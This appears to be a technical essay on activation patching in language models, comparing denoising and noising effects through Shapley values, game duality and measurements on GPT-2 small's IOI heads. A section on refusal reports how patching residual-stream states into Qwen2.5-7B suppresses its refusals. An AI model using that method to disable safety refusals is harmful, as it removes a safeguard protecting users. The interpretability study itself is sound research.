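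The query, key and value game in *Circuit Fingerprints* also qualifies. None of the three channels feeds another, and the game's value is computed from the head's output, which depends only on these channels.

The game among all 144 heads of GPT-2 small fails both conditions, because later heads read the outputs of earlier ones, and MLPs and token embeddings carry information around the heads. In v₁(N), every head is clean but the embeddings are still corrupted, so this is not the clean run. Similarly, v₂(∅) is not the corrupted run, because the embeddings are clean even though every head is corrupted. The Shapley values in each game add up to that game's v(N) − v(∅), which need not be 1. If M is the only player, its Shapley value is D in the denoising game and Z in the noising game.

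Making the embeddings and MLPs players closes the bypass, so the two games agree on the empty and full coalitions. They still differ in between because every other component depends on the embeddings. Restoring the embeddings in the corrupted run restores the entire network, so every coalition that contains them scores 1 in the denoising game. In the noising game, a coalition without the embeddings scores 0 because all its live components receive corrupted inputs.

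### A chain that is both OR and AND

The smallest case in which feeding alone separates the games is a chain:

input → A → B → output

Each component copies what it receives, and the output copies B. The input is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The results follow from the definitions without any experiment on a real model.

In the corrupted run, setting A to 1 makes B copy a 1, so the score rises to 1. Setting B to 1 also raises it to 1. In the clean run, setting either component to 0 lowers the score to 0. Both components therefore have D = 1 and Z = 1. The full games are:

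| Coalition S | Denoising game | Noising game |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 0 |
| {A} | 1 | 0 |
| {B} | 1 | 0 |
| {A, B} | 1 | 1 |

The denoising game is an OR because caching either clean activation is enough. The noising game is an AND because a coalition of A alone leaves B cached at 0, and a coalition of B alone leaves B live but copying a 0 from A.

No single game between A and B can contain all four patching effects. If v(∅) = 0 and v({A, B}) = 1, then D(A) = 1 requires v({A}) = 1, but Z(B) = v({A, B}) − v({A}) = 1 requires v({A}) = 0.

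The direction gap of zero is misleading here because it subtracts one end of an OR game from the opposite end of an AND game. Within the denoising game the gap is −1 for each component, and within the noising game it is +1. In each game, the Shapley value is 1/2 for both A and B, while the two-direction mean is 1 for each. For a chain of k copying components, each Shapley value is 1/k, while the two-direction means add up to k.

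The two games give the same Shapley values for a chain, but not for every circuit. Suppose B still copies A, but the output now also depends directly on A and is 1 only if both A and B are 1. In the denoising game, restoring A alone restores the output because B copies it, while restoring B alone has no effect. A's Shapley value is therefore 1 and B's is 0. In the noising game, both must be in the coalition, so each gets 1/2. The games divide the score differently even though no information bypasses the two components and both games run from 0 to 1.

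Heimersheim and Nanda's suggestion that components in series behave like AND gates fits the noising game. In GPT-2 small, Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with one of the heads that supply it (the duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads). Corrupting both heads always did less damage than the sum of the damages from corrupting each alone, and the gap ranged from 0.004 to 0.503 units of logit difference. The copying chain is an extreme case, since corrupting A and B together does damage of 1, while the separate damages sum to 2.

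But a series arrangement doesn't by itself produce an AND-like direction gap. The copying chain has a gap of zero, whereas the supplying heads in GPT-2 small have D near 0 and a positive Z, so something else must be missing when a researcher restores one of them. With the three-name corruption, a likely candidate is the name "Mary", because restoring the signal that a name was repeated can't make the name movers copy "Mary" from a prompt that mentions only Alice, Bob and Charlie.

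### What a cached activation brings with it

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching a late clean activation into the corrupted run also brings in the effects of every earlier component. This is why the neuron in their "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit has D = 1. In the chain, B's cached 1 already includes A's contribution, so the coalition {B} in the denoising game includes more than B's own contribution. With the same coalition in the noising game, B computes its output from a corrupted input.

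Downstream components create the opposite problem, because a live component outside S may not stay corrupted. *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) treats two mediators, M₁ and M₂, with M₁ feeding M₂. With a' for the baseline, its pure indirect effect through M₁ is

Y(a', M₁(a), M₂(a', M₁(a))) − Y(a', M₁(a'), M₂(a', M₁(a')))

The first M₂ receives the clean M₁(a), although the rest of its input is still at baseline. Changing M₁ therefore changes M₂ too, and the formula includes the result in M₁'s contribution. Freezing M₂ at its baseline activation would remove that part.

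Following paths from input to output makes both effects visible at once. Imagine that every path has its own copy of the prompt, which can be clean or corrupted, and let w be the score for a given set of clean paths. The two games then become

v₁(S) = w(paths that pass through at least one member of S)

v₂(S) = w(paths that pass through no component outside S)

The chain's only path passes through a member of S if S contains either component, which gives the OR. It avoids every component outside S only if S contains both, which gives the AND. The paths that pass through S and the paths that avoid every component outside S are the same for every S if and only if each path passes through exactly one component. This restates the two earlier conditions, since one component feeds the other when a path passes through two, and a path through none is a bypass.

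D(i) and Z(i) always belong to the same game of paths. Denoising makes every path through i clean and leaves the others corrupted, while noising corrupts the paths through i and leaves the others clean. The game between a component and its bypass merges the paths into these two groups. Different components can have paths in common, though. In the chain, A and B lie on the same single path, so each gets full credit for it.

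The same distinction explains why, as Heimersheim and Nanda observe, denoising can succeed by restoring only a cross-section of a circuit, while a noising test preserves the answer only if the full circuit stays clean. In their "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, restoring two connections is enough to bring back the answer, but keeping the answer while corrupting everything else requires leaving three connections clean.

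### Frozen components and separate paths

One way to obtain a single game is to fix the components in S at their clean activations and all others at their corrupted ones, counting the embeddings as a component. Patching one component then doesn't change any other, so adding a component to the empty coalition and removing it from the full one become ends of the same game.

The new effects differ from the original D and Z. In the chain, only B feeds directly into the output, so B gets a Shapley value of 1 and A gets 0. In a transformer, freezing every head, MLP and embedding turns the final residual stream into a sum of stored activations. The logit difference is linear in that stream apart from the final normalization, so normalization is the only interaction left. A duplicate-token head, which acts through later heads, would get almost no credit. Freezing removes the conflict between the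 games by removing most of the interactions a researcher might want to study.

Freezing also requires combinations of values that the network wouldn't produce on its own, such as A at 1 and B at 0 when B copies A. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes a related problem with input features, where some coalitions have no defined value because they involve impossible combinations. A network still returns an output when a researcher sets its activations to incompatible values, but we may learn little from that output about how the network normally works.

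Path patching is more selective because it changes only the signal one component sends to another. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale* (2023) explains that overwriting a node measures its total effect on a later node, while overwriting the connection between them measures the direct effect. Path patching can therefore distinguish two structures that Heimersheim and Nanda say look identical under ordinary patching. In one, A affects the output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B also receives A's signal and then strengthens or cancels it.

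Even with connections as the players, we still have to choose which game to use, because connections can also lie in series. The chain has three connections (input to A, A to B, and B to the output). They form an OR in the denoising game, because restoring any one of them restores the score, and an AND in the noising game, because corrupting any one destroys it.

Pearl's path-specific effects belong to the noising version. He selects a set of connections, lets the treatment spread through them, and holds every other connection at its baseline value. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that D is the path-specific effect obtained by blocking only the connections that bypass M. So in a game of connections with Pearl's rule, D is the value of a large coalition that includes everything upstream and downstream of M, not the contribution of one connection joining an empty coalition.

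Whole paths do make a consistent set of players, since each has its own copy of the input. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* uses this approach for two mediators, where the first feeds the second. There are four paths: directly to the outcome, through the first mediator alone, through the second alone, and through both in turn. Each path's effect has eight versions, depending on which of the other three paths are on. The four effects measured with all other paths off don't generally add up to the total effect.

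To get effects that add up, the paper turns the paths on one at a time, starting with the direct path, and measures each effect with the earlier paths still on. This is one of the 24 possible orders in a game where the four paths are the players. The Shapley value averages a path's effect over all 24, from the orders where it joins first, with all other paths off, to those where it joins last, with all other paths on.

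The obstacle in a language model is the number of paths. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 heads or none, and then through the MLP or around it, which gives 26 possibilities. Twelve layers give 26¹², or about 10¹⁷ paths, before counting token positions. A researcher could merge paths into a manageable number of groups, but the groups must not overlap, and "all paths through head A" and "all paths through head B" overlap whenever one head feeds the other.

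### Causal and asymmetric Shapley values

Two variants of the Shapley value deal explicitly with players that influence each other. One of them, causal Shapley values, changes how the value of a coalition S is computed: the features in S are set by intervention, and the others respond according to the causal structure. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* notes that Causal SHAP, a method of this kind, leaves the rest of the Shapley formula unchanged and keeps all four of the usual requirements.

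When patching starts from the corrupted prompt, this rule gives the denoising game, in which the components in S are fixed at their cached clean activations and the rest run live. The chain is still an OR, so A and B get 1/2 each. The rule gives a reason to choose the denoising game, but noising a single component still measures the end of the noising game.

Asymmetric Shapley values instead change the averaging by using only orders that respect a chosen causal order, usually with causes before their effects. This gives up the requirement to treat interchangeable players equally. In the chain, only the order A then B remains. A gets all the credit in the denoising game, because its clean activation restores the score before B joins. In the noising game, B gets all the credit, because A changes nothing while B is still held at its cached corrupted value.

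The table compares these rules on the chain and on the circuit in which the output also reads A directly and needs both components.

| Rule | Chain: A | Chain: B | Output needs both: A | Output needs both: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-direction mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value, denoising game | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value, noising game | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value, all components frozen | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
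| Denoising game, A always first | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Noising game, A always first | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In every row except the two-direction mean, the shares sum to exactly 1. Fixing the order widens the difference between the games, since the first component to join gets all the credit in the denoising game and none in the noising game. Choosing a causal order therefore doesn't remove the need to decide which components are cached and which are live.

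## How far apart are the two directions in real language models?

The rankings of GPT-2 small's attention heads by D and by Z are almost the same on some tasks and only loosely related on others. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured both effects for every attention head in GPT-2 small, medium and XL, and in models from the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They ran each patch in full instead of using faster gradient-based estimates, so approximation error can't explain the differences.

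### Rank agreement

They compared the two orders using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. One of the tasks, Greater-Than, uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any ending above 32 is a sensible continuation. The results for GPT-2 small are:

| Task | What the corruption changes | Correlation of D and Z ranks |
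|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word, between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI, names swapped | Which of the two names is the right answer | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | The word that sets the gender | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | The ending of the first year, to 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI, new names | All the names | 0.509 |

The correlation can be even lower in larger models, such as 0.15 for IOI with new names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for Greater-Than in GPT-2 XL.

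Rank correlations exaggerate some of the disagreement, because they weight every head equally and most heads have very little effect. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the heads ranked 19th to 129th by D have effects between +0.020 and −0.012 units of logit difference, so tiny changes can reorder most of the list. GPT-2 medium has 384 heads and GPT-2 XL has 1,200, so part of the drop in rank correlation in larger models may come from more heads with effects near zero. The individual effects are a better guide to how much the directions disagree.

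### The heads of the IOI circuit

Vaidvanathan and colleagues made the detailed IOI measurements on 1,000 prompt pairs in GPT-2 small, using the three-name corruption ("new names" in the table above). The next table shows the average effects of seven heads, measured in logit difference. Rank 1 is the most positive effect and rank 144 the most negative.

| Head | Group | D | Z | Gap | Rank by D | Rank by Z |
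|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 | +0.294 | −2.281 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 | +0.113 | −0.368 | 4 | 20 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.214 | +1.236 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.082 | +1.062 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | +0.544 | +0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 | 144 | 144 |

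The gaps between the two directions are large. Head 9.9 has the biggest denoising effect in the model, nearly nine times its noising effect. Head 8.6 has the biggest noising effect, but its denoising effect is close to zero.

The pattern is clearer when the effects are added up within each group:

| Group | Heads | Sum of D | Sum of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | +4.48 | +0.20 |
| Backup name movers | 8 | +1.07 | +0.45 |
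| S-inhibition | 4 | +0.56 | +3.67 |
| Duplicate-token, previous-token and induction | 9 | −0.13 | +3.42 |
| Negative name movers | 2 | −2.46 | −2.08 |

With denoising, most of the positive effect comes from the name movers, the heads that write a name to the output, while with noising most comes from heads that detect the repeated name and steer the name movers away from it. A researcher who used only one direction would see little sign that the other group of heads mattered.

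Suppose each researcher kept the 26 top-ranked heads, the same number as in the published circuit. The noising list would contain 19 of the circuit's heads, including all nine duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads, but would omit name mover 9.6 and backup head 9.0. The denoising list would contain 14 of the circuit's heads, including only one of those nine, head 5.5. Both lists would omit the two negative name movers because their effects are negative. Ranking heads by absolute effect would bring these two back and move 9.6 up to ninth place among the circuit's heads in the noising order.

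D varies so much between prompt pairs that its standard deviation is larger than its average for 22 of the 26 heads. The averages are still precise because there are 1,000 pairs, but they don't reliably predict D for a single pair.

### What makes the gap large or small

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the gap depends on three things: how far the change of prompt moves the component's output, how far it moves the bypass, and how curved the rest of the network is in between. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output and δ_B the change in the bypass, both from the corrupted run to the clean one. Then

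Z − D = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

H is the Hessian of the output score, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the residual streams of the four runs (clean, corrupted, denoised and noised). The Hessian is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the score curves as the residual stream changes.

To derive the formula, let g(s, t) be the score when the component has moved a fraction s of the way from corrupted to clean and the bypass a fraction t. The two effects are

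D = g(1, 0) − g(0, 0)

Z = g(1, 1) − g(0, 1)

D and Z both measure the change in g as s goes from 0 to 1, but D holds t at 0 and Z holds it at 1. Each effect is the integral over s of the slope of g in the s direction, so the gap between them is the integral of the difference between the two slopes. That difference is itself an integral over t, which makes the gap a double integral of the mixed second derivative of g. By the chain rule, that derivative is δ_Mᵀ H δ_B. This requires g to be smooth, and the softmax, normalization and activation functions in these language models are smooth.

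The size of the gap is therefore at most the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the largest curvature in the parallelogram. The gap must be zero if δ_M or δ_B is zero, or if the two effects add, as they do when the rest of the network is linear between the four runs.

An example shows why similar prompts produce small gaps. Suppose the score is x times y, where the component supplies x and the bypass supplies y, and both are 1 in the corrupted run. If both rise to 2 in the clean run, then D = 1 and Z = 2, so the gap is half of Z. If both rise only to 1.1, then D = 0.10 and Z = 0.11, so the gap is an eleventh of Z. The gap shrinks faster than D and Z because it is proportional to the square of the change in x and y, and they are roughly proportional to the change itself.

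To test the formula, Vaidvanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched activations of six IOI heads from their clean to their corrupted values. The gap grew roughly linearly with distance. The formula predicts this if the curvature stays roughly constant, because only δ_M was changing.

The same reasoning could explain an older result from Vig and colleagues, who found that D and Z were nearly equal for attention heads on a set of gender-bias prompts. Their framework assumed no interaction. Their corruption changed a single pronoun, so δ_M and δ_B were probably both small.

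### Prompts that can swap roles

D and Z can also agree on average, regardless of distance, when each prompt pair is used both ways round. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) studies pairs in which one prompt leads to a short-term choice and the other to a long-term one, and points out that denoising each pair both ways round gives the same results as noising and denoising it one way round.

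The same is true of IOI with swapped names, where "Mary" is right on one prompt and "John" on the other. Noising a head means running the first prompt with the head's activation from the second. If the two prompts exchange roles, the same run is a denoising run. The logit difference changes sign because the right answer has changed, so the Z of the original pair equals the D of the reversed pair. The gap therefore has the same size in both pairs but opposite signs.

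If a dataset contains each prompt pair in both orders, the average gap between noising and denoising is exactly zero for every head, however strongly the heads interact on individual prompts. The average gap should also be close to zero if names are assigned randomly. The correlation of 0.919 for swapped names is therefore weak evidence that heads interact less on these prompts, and the same may apply to subject-verb agreement if singular and plural subjects are equally common. The average absolute gap across pairs would be a better test. Replacing all the names breaks the symmetry because neither "Mary" nor "John" appears in the corrupted prompt.

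The choice of corruption also determines which heads a researcher can find. When the corruption swaps the names, all four induction heads drop out of the top 26 by Z. One of them, head 5.5, ranks second when the corruption replaces all the names with new ones.

### Compiled programs

Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights. Researchers test circuit-finding methods on the resulting models because the correct circuit is known in advance. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the gap between the two directions in 129 of these models. In 99 of them, the gap was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output.

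Tracr gives each program variable its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Noising and denoising a component can give different effects only if some later operation combines its variable with another that the corruption also changes, for example by comparing two counts. Otherwise the effects add. A method may therefore perform well on these programs without being tested on a case where the choice of direction matters.

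### Patching groups of heads

The effects of corrupting single heads don't predict the effect of corrupting many at once. Corrupting the 26 circuit heads of GPT-2 small together lowers the logit difference by 4.75, although their separate noising effects add up to 5.66. Corrupting all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The drop was smaller with all 144 heads corrupted than with just the 26 on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few unusual prompts can't explain the result.

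Corrupting the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is clean, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is corrupted. These heads therefore help the model only when the circuit works, and otherwise push it towards the wrong name.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the difference between these two effects a cross-interaction, here −1.08 − 1.44 = −2.52. For two heads, it is the interaction counted from the clean run, as before, which is the damage from corrupting both minus the sum of the damages from corrupting each alone. A negative cross-interaction means that each head matters less once the other is corrupted. An AND gate has a negative cross-interaction because corrupting either input does all the damage, so corrupting the other as well adds nothing. Its direction gap is still positive, because the gap compares a component's effect in the corrupted run with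 its effect in the clean run, and in an AND gate the effect grows from 0 to 1.

The cross-interaction is the dividend of a game whose players are corruptions and whose value is the damage. With more than two components, the cross-interaction of A and B is minus the sum of the dividends m(T) over all sets T that contain both. A head's direction gap can't be calculated from its measured cross-interactions, because these all come from the noising game and the gap also depends on a denoising run.

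The cross-interaction is negative for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head that supplies it. It is strongest (−0.503) between S-inhibition head 8.6 and induction head 5.5. Corrupting 5.5 lowers the score by 1.08 when everything else is clean, but by only 0.58 when 8.6 is already corrupted. The effect that remains must reach the output without depending on 8.6, for instance through the other S-inhibition heads.

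Serial and overlapping components can occur together. In the Greater-Than task, earlier work described the first MLPs of GPT-2 small as a chain in which each relies on those before it, except that MLP 2 does not rely on MLP 1. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found negative cross-interactions between MLP 0 and each of the next three MLPs, from −0.29 to −0.39, which fits a chain. But the cross-interaction between MLPs 1 and 2 is +0.22, because each partly compensates for the loss of the other. Ablating MLP 1 alone lowers performance by 0.37 and ablating MLP 2 alone lowers it by 0.52, while ablating both lowers it by 1.11.

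### Backup heads that do not behave like an OR gate

A backup in an OR gate should have a negative direction gap, and its noising effect should rise once the component it backs up is removed. The table gives both quantities for the eight backup name movers. The last column is each head's Z in the otherwise clean model plus its cross-interaction with the three name movers.

| Head | Gap | Z, name movers clean | Z, name movers corrupted |
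|---|---|---|---|
| 10.2 | −0.07 | +0.05 | +0.31 |
| 10.6 | −0.13 | +0.18 | +0.27 |
| 10.10 | −0.37 | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| 10.1 | −0.15 | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| 9.0 | −0.10 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 11.9 | +0.02 | +0.05 | +0.11 |
| 11.2 | 0.00 | −0.36 | +0.24 |
| 9.7 | +0.18 | +0.34 | +0.36 |

Only heads 10.2 and 10.6 clearly have both a negative gap and a larger effect when the name movers are corrupted. Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 have negative gaps, but corrupting the name movers hardly changes their effects. Something else must produce their gaps, perhaps the final normalization or a later head that suppresses names, such as 11.10. Heads 11.9 and 11.2 do start to contribute more when the name movers are corrupted, but this can't be seen in their gaps.

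The three unresponsive heads are surprising because Wang and colleagues described them as close copies of the name movers. But their measurement differed from Z. They ablated the name movers with average activations and selected backup heads by their direct effect on the output. Z also includes the responses of later heads, so a head could write the right name more strongly without its Z rising.

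### Vision-language models

The two directions also give different results in models that answer questions about images. In *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026) asked three such models whether one object was, for example, to the left or right of another, and swapped the two objects to make the corrupted image. They ranked the attention heads by denoising effect and then tested the top-ranked heads as groups, replacing each ablated head's output with its average.

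Ministral3-3B's language model has 832 heads. Ablating the top seven removed more than 90% of the effect, but keeping only those seven intact restored almost nothing. As a group, they therefore have a D near 0 and a Z above 0.9, like the inputs of an AND gate. In all three models, restoring half of the effect took at least 71% of the heads.

The heads look far more sufficient in the experiment with swapped objects, where a single head restored up to 32% of the effect in Ministral and up to 100% in Gemma3-4B. In that experiment, the rest of the model was still processing a normal image, whereas average outputs disable most of what the heads do. Much of the AND-like pattern may therefore come from how severely the baseline damages the model.

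### Refusal

In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B questions with two possible answers, A and B. One version of the prompt told the model to answer and the other told it to refuse. They then copied the whole residual stream at the last prompt token from one run into the other.

If refusal is the behaviour of interest, the refusing run is the clean one, and copying the answering state into it is noising. At layers 22 and 26, this made the model give the right answer every time and cut explicit refusals from 100% to 50%, so some outputs contained both a refusal and the right answer. Copying the refusing state into the answering run is denoising, and it produced no refusals at any of the three layers tested. Measured by refusal rate, Z is 0.5 and D is 0.

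The gap depends on which outcome is measured. The denoising patch lowered the answer rate from 100% to 50% at layer 16, 34% at layer 22 and 0% at layer 26. At layer 26, patching a single token is therefore enough to switch answering fully on or off, but not to produce a refusal.

Liu and colleagues also report a gap of 0.50 in how often the model preferred the right letter to the wrong one. The rate was 1.00 after copying in the answering state and 0.50 after copying in the refusing state. But the unpatched runs have the same two rates, so each patch moved the model all the way to the other run's level. On the rescaled score, D and Z would both be 1.

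At layer 16, the refusal rate rose from 0% when the patch covered only the last token to 66% with the last two and 84% with the last three. Adding the fourth-to-last token brought it back to 0%. If the tokens are players in a Shapley calculation, that token has a marginal contribution of −0.84 to the coalition of the other three.

Single-token patches worked fully in both directions when the instruction was to give the wrong letter instead of refusing. This suggests that not all instructions that override the right answer produce the asymmetry. In seven models from four families, single-token patches restored explicit refusals only in Llama-3.1-8B, at a rate of 17%. The opposite patch released the answer in five models, but neither direction changed what the two larger Qwen models wrote.

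### Copying and deductive reasoning

A small transformer in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) shows the opposite pattern. Supplying clean keys and values to its second attention layer fully restored its accuracy on a copying task, but removing that layer left the behaviour mostly intact. The first attention layer had written the answer to the residual stream, so either layer could supply it. This is close to an OR gate, although the removal replaced the layer's activations with average ones instead of corrupted ones.

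Other components have strong effects in both directions or weak effects in both. In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) gave five models logic puzzles made of facts and rules. They looked for heads that read the relevant information and heads that determine the next step, such as which rule to apply. For each role, they ranked the heads by denoising effect and patched the top 3% together on new puzzles.

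The decision heads had large effects in both directions. Denoising them restored nearly all of the logit difference when the model was choosing a fact or a rule, and about 60–85% when it was deciding whether to stop adding facts. Noising them removed most of the logit difference. Large effects in both directions don't rule out interactions with earlier components, since a copying chain also has D = 1 and Z = 1.

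Most groups of reading heads had much smaller effects in both directions. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that many heads read overlapping information, so others make up for any that are lost. Simple redundancy would explain the low Z but not the low D, because restoring one complete copy should produce a high D. The results fit better if each group carries only part of the information and other heads can replace that part, much like the second "Nobel" head with D = 0 and Z = 0. The ranking may also contribute, because a search based on denoising misses heads like 8.6, whose importance appears only under noising.

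### Semantic relations

*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) studies how Llama 3.1 8B represents relations between words. Diera and Scherp used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each relation, they chose 256 features and either added them to sentences about unrelated words or removed them from sentences about related ones. They then measured the prediction of a probe, a simple classifier trained to read the relation from the model's activations.

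| Relation | Example | Switched to the relation after adding | Lost the relation after removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy (more general) | dog → animal | 69% | 35% |
| Hyponymy (more specific) | dog → beagle | 75% | 41% |
| Antonymy | happy → sad | 79% | 62% |
| Synonymy | happy → joyful | 66% | 24% |

Removing the features also lowered the probe's margin for the correct relation by 0.94 standardized units for hyponymy but only 0.18 for hypernymy. Diera and Scherp conclude that the model stores hypernymy redundantly, which would make the hypernymy features OR-like.

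The design makes that conclusion uncertain. The probe computes each relation's score as a weighted sum, so exchanging the same two sets of feature values would change that score equally in both directions. This is the linear case, in which the gap must be zero. The differences in the table must arise because the two experiments started from different sentences and changed the features by different amounts, and because the final prediction depends on which relation scores highest. They may reflect the probe and the choice of sentences more than redundancy inside the model.

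## What does the Shapley average do to AND-like and OR-like components?

Every component of a k-way AND or OR gate has a Shapley value of 1/k, even though the two gates have opposite patching effects (D = 0 and Z = 1 for AND, D = 1 and Z = 0 for OR). This assumes that both effects come from a single game.

To see why, suppose the components join in a random order. In an AND gate, the score rises from 0 to 1 when the last of the k components joins, and each component is last in 1/k of the orders. In an OR gate, the score rises when the first one joins, and each is also first in 1/k of the orders. Components outside the gate don't change these fractions.

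The k components are interchangeable, so any rule that gives interchangeable components equal credit and shares out exactly the total must give each of them 1/k. The Shapley value is only one such rule, so less symmetrical circuits are a harder test of it.

### Swapping the two directions

Game theorists have a general explanation for the match between the gates, called duality. If v(∅) = 0, as on the rescaled score, the dual of a game v is

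v*(S) = v(N) − v(N without S)

*Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) interprets the dual in terms of voting. If v(S) = 1 means the members of S can pass a proposal by themselves, v*(S) = 1 means they can block it, because the others can't pass it without them. In patching, v*(S) is the score lost when the components in S are corrupted and the others are clean.

Taking the dual swaps the two patching effects:

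D in the dual game = v*({i}) − v*(∅) = v(N) − v(N without i) = Z(i)

Z in the dual game = v*(N) − v*(N without i) = v({i}) − v(∅) = D(i)

It also turns an OR gate into an AND gate. An OR gate loses its score only if every input is corrupted, so v*(S) is 1 only when S contains all of them.

Each component has the same Shapley value in the dual game as in the original. Suppose component i joins the dual game after the components in S. Its contribution is v(N without S) − v(N without S and i), which is what i adds in the original game to the components that come after it in the order. Reversing the order puts those components before i, so i's contribution to the dual game in any order equals its contribution to the original game in the reverse order. The Shapley value averages over all orders, which include the reverse of each one, so i's average contribution is the same in both games.

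A researcher therefore can't tell from the Shapley values alone which patching direction had the larger effect, even if the values are exact for every component. Duality also explains why the two games on the copying chain gave A and B the same shares. The chain's denoising game is an OR and its noising game is an AND, so each is the dual of the other.

The two-direction mean (D + Z)/2 is also the same in a game and its dual. Abe proves that for games with scores of 0 or 1 and at least three players, only the Shapley value meets five requirements:

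- The credits add up to the total.
- Interchangeable players get equal credit.
- A player who never matters gets none.
- The credits are the same in the dual game.
- If no single player is indispensable in either of two games, the credits in "win at least one" and "win both" add up to the credits in the two games.

The Shapley value has every property on Abe's list, while the plain two-direction mean lacks only the first, which is that the values add up to the total.

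### Owen's integral

The curve g(t), which gives a component's expected effect when each other component is clean with probability t, goes back to the game theorist Guillermo Owen. Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, extended a game from whole players to fractions of players. Let x_j be the probability that component j is clean, independently of the others. The extension is then the expected score:

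f(x) = sum over all S of v(S) × (product of x_j for j in S) × (product of 1 − x_j for j outside S)

This function is linear in each x_j and equals v at the corners of the cube, where every x_j is 0 or 1. Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use Owen's result that the Shapley value is the integral of the derivative of f with respect to x_i along the cube's main diagonal, where all the probabilities equal t. The derivative there is

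g(t) = sum over all S not containing i of t^|S| × (1 − t)^(n − 1 − |S|) × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

and the Shapley value is

φ(i) = ∫ g(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = 1

To see why, suppose each component joins at a random time between 0 and 1, which makes all orders equally likely. If component i joins at time t, each other component has already joined with probability t, so i's expected contribution is g(t). Averaging g(t) over t gives the integral.

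The curve still runs from g(0) = D to g(1) = Z. The AND and OR curves, t^(k − 1) and (1 − t)^(k − 1), are mirror images by duality, and the area under each is 1/k.

Other rules weight the same curve differently. The Banzhaf value, an alternative to the Shapley value in the study of voting, averages a component's marginal contributions over all coalitions with equal weight. Owen (1975), in *Multilinear extensions and the banzhaf value*, showed that it equals the derivative at the midpoint of the cube, g(1/2). The table compares the rules on gates with ten inputs.

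| Rule | Part of the curve | Each input, AND | Each input, OR | Sum, AND | Sum, OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | t = 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Z | t = 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Two-direction mean | Half at each end | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Banzhaf value | t = 1/2 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Shapley value | Evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

The Banzhaf value is tiny for both gates because a random coalition rarely includes all nine other inputs of the AND gate or excludes all nine other inputs of the OR gate. With 144 heads, about 95% of random coalitions of the other 143 contain between 60 and 83 heads, so the Banzhaf value depends very little on coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full.

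The credits for every AND gate sum to its full effect only if the curve is weighted evenly. For a gate with k components, the average of t^(k − 1) must be 1/k, and the uniform distribution is the only distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 that satisfies this for every k.

### When the plain mean is exact

The Shapley value divides each dividend m(T) equally among the members of T, because the area under t^(|T| − 1) is 1/|T|. The two-direction mean instead gives every member half of each shared dividend, since Z includes it in full and D leaves it out. The difference between the two is

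(D + Z)/2 − φ(i) = sum of (1/2 − 1/|T|) × m(T) over all sets T that contain i and at least one other component

The factor is zero for pairs, so the two-direction mean equals the Shapley value whenever components interact at most in pairs. In that case, g(t) is a straight line, and its average is the mean of its ends. The factor is 1/6 for a set of three and 2/5 for a set of ten. The ten-way AND has a single nonzero dividend, equal to 1, so its two-direction mean is 0.5, while the Shapley value is 0.1. The ten-way OR has many dividends of both signs, but by duality its error is the same.

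*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) treats attention heads as players and keeps only the single and pairwise dividends, because even the 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 have 4,096 subsets. With only these dividends, the two-direction mean equals the Shapley value. But measured noising effects also include the dividends of larger sets, and the paper finds negative dividends for sets of three heads. Dropping one of these negative dividends makes the estimated share of each head in the set too high by a third of the dividend's size, while the two-direction mean makes it too low by a sixth.

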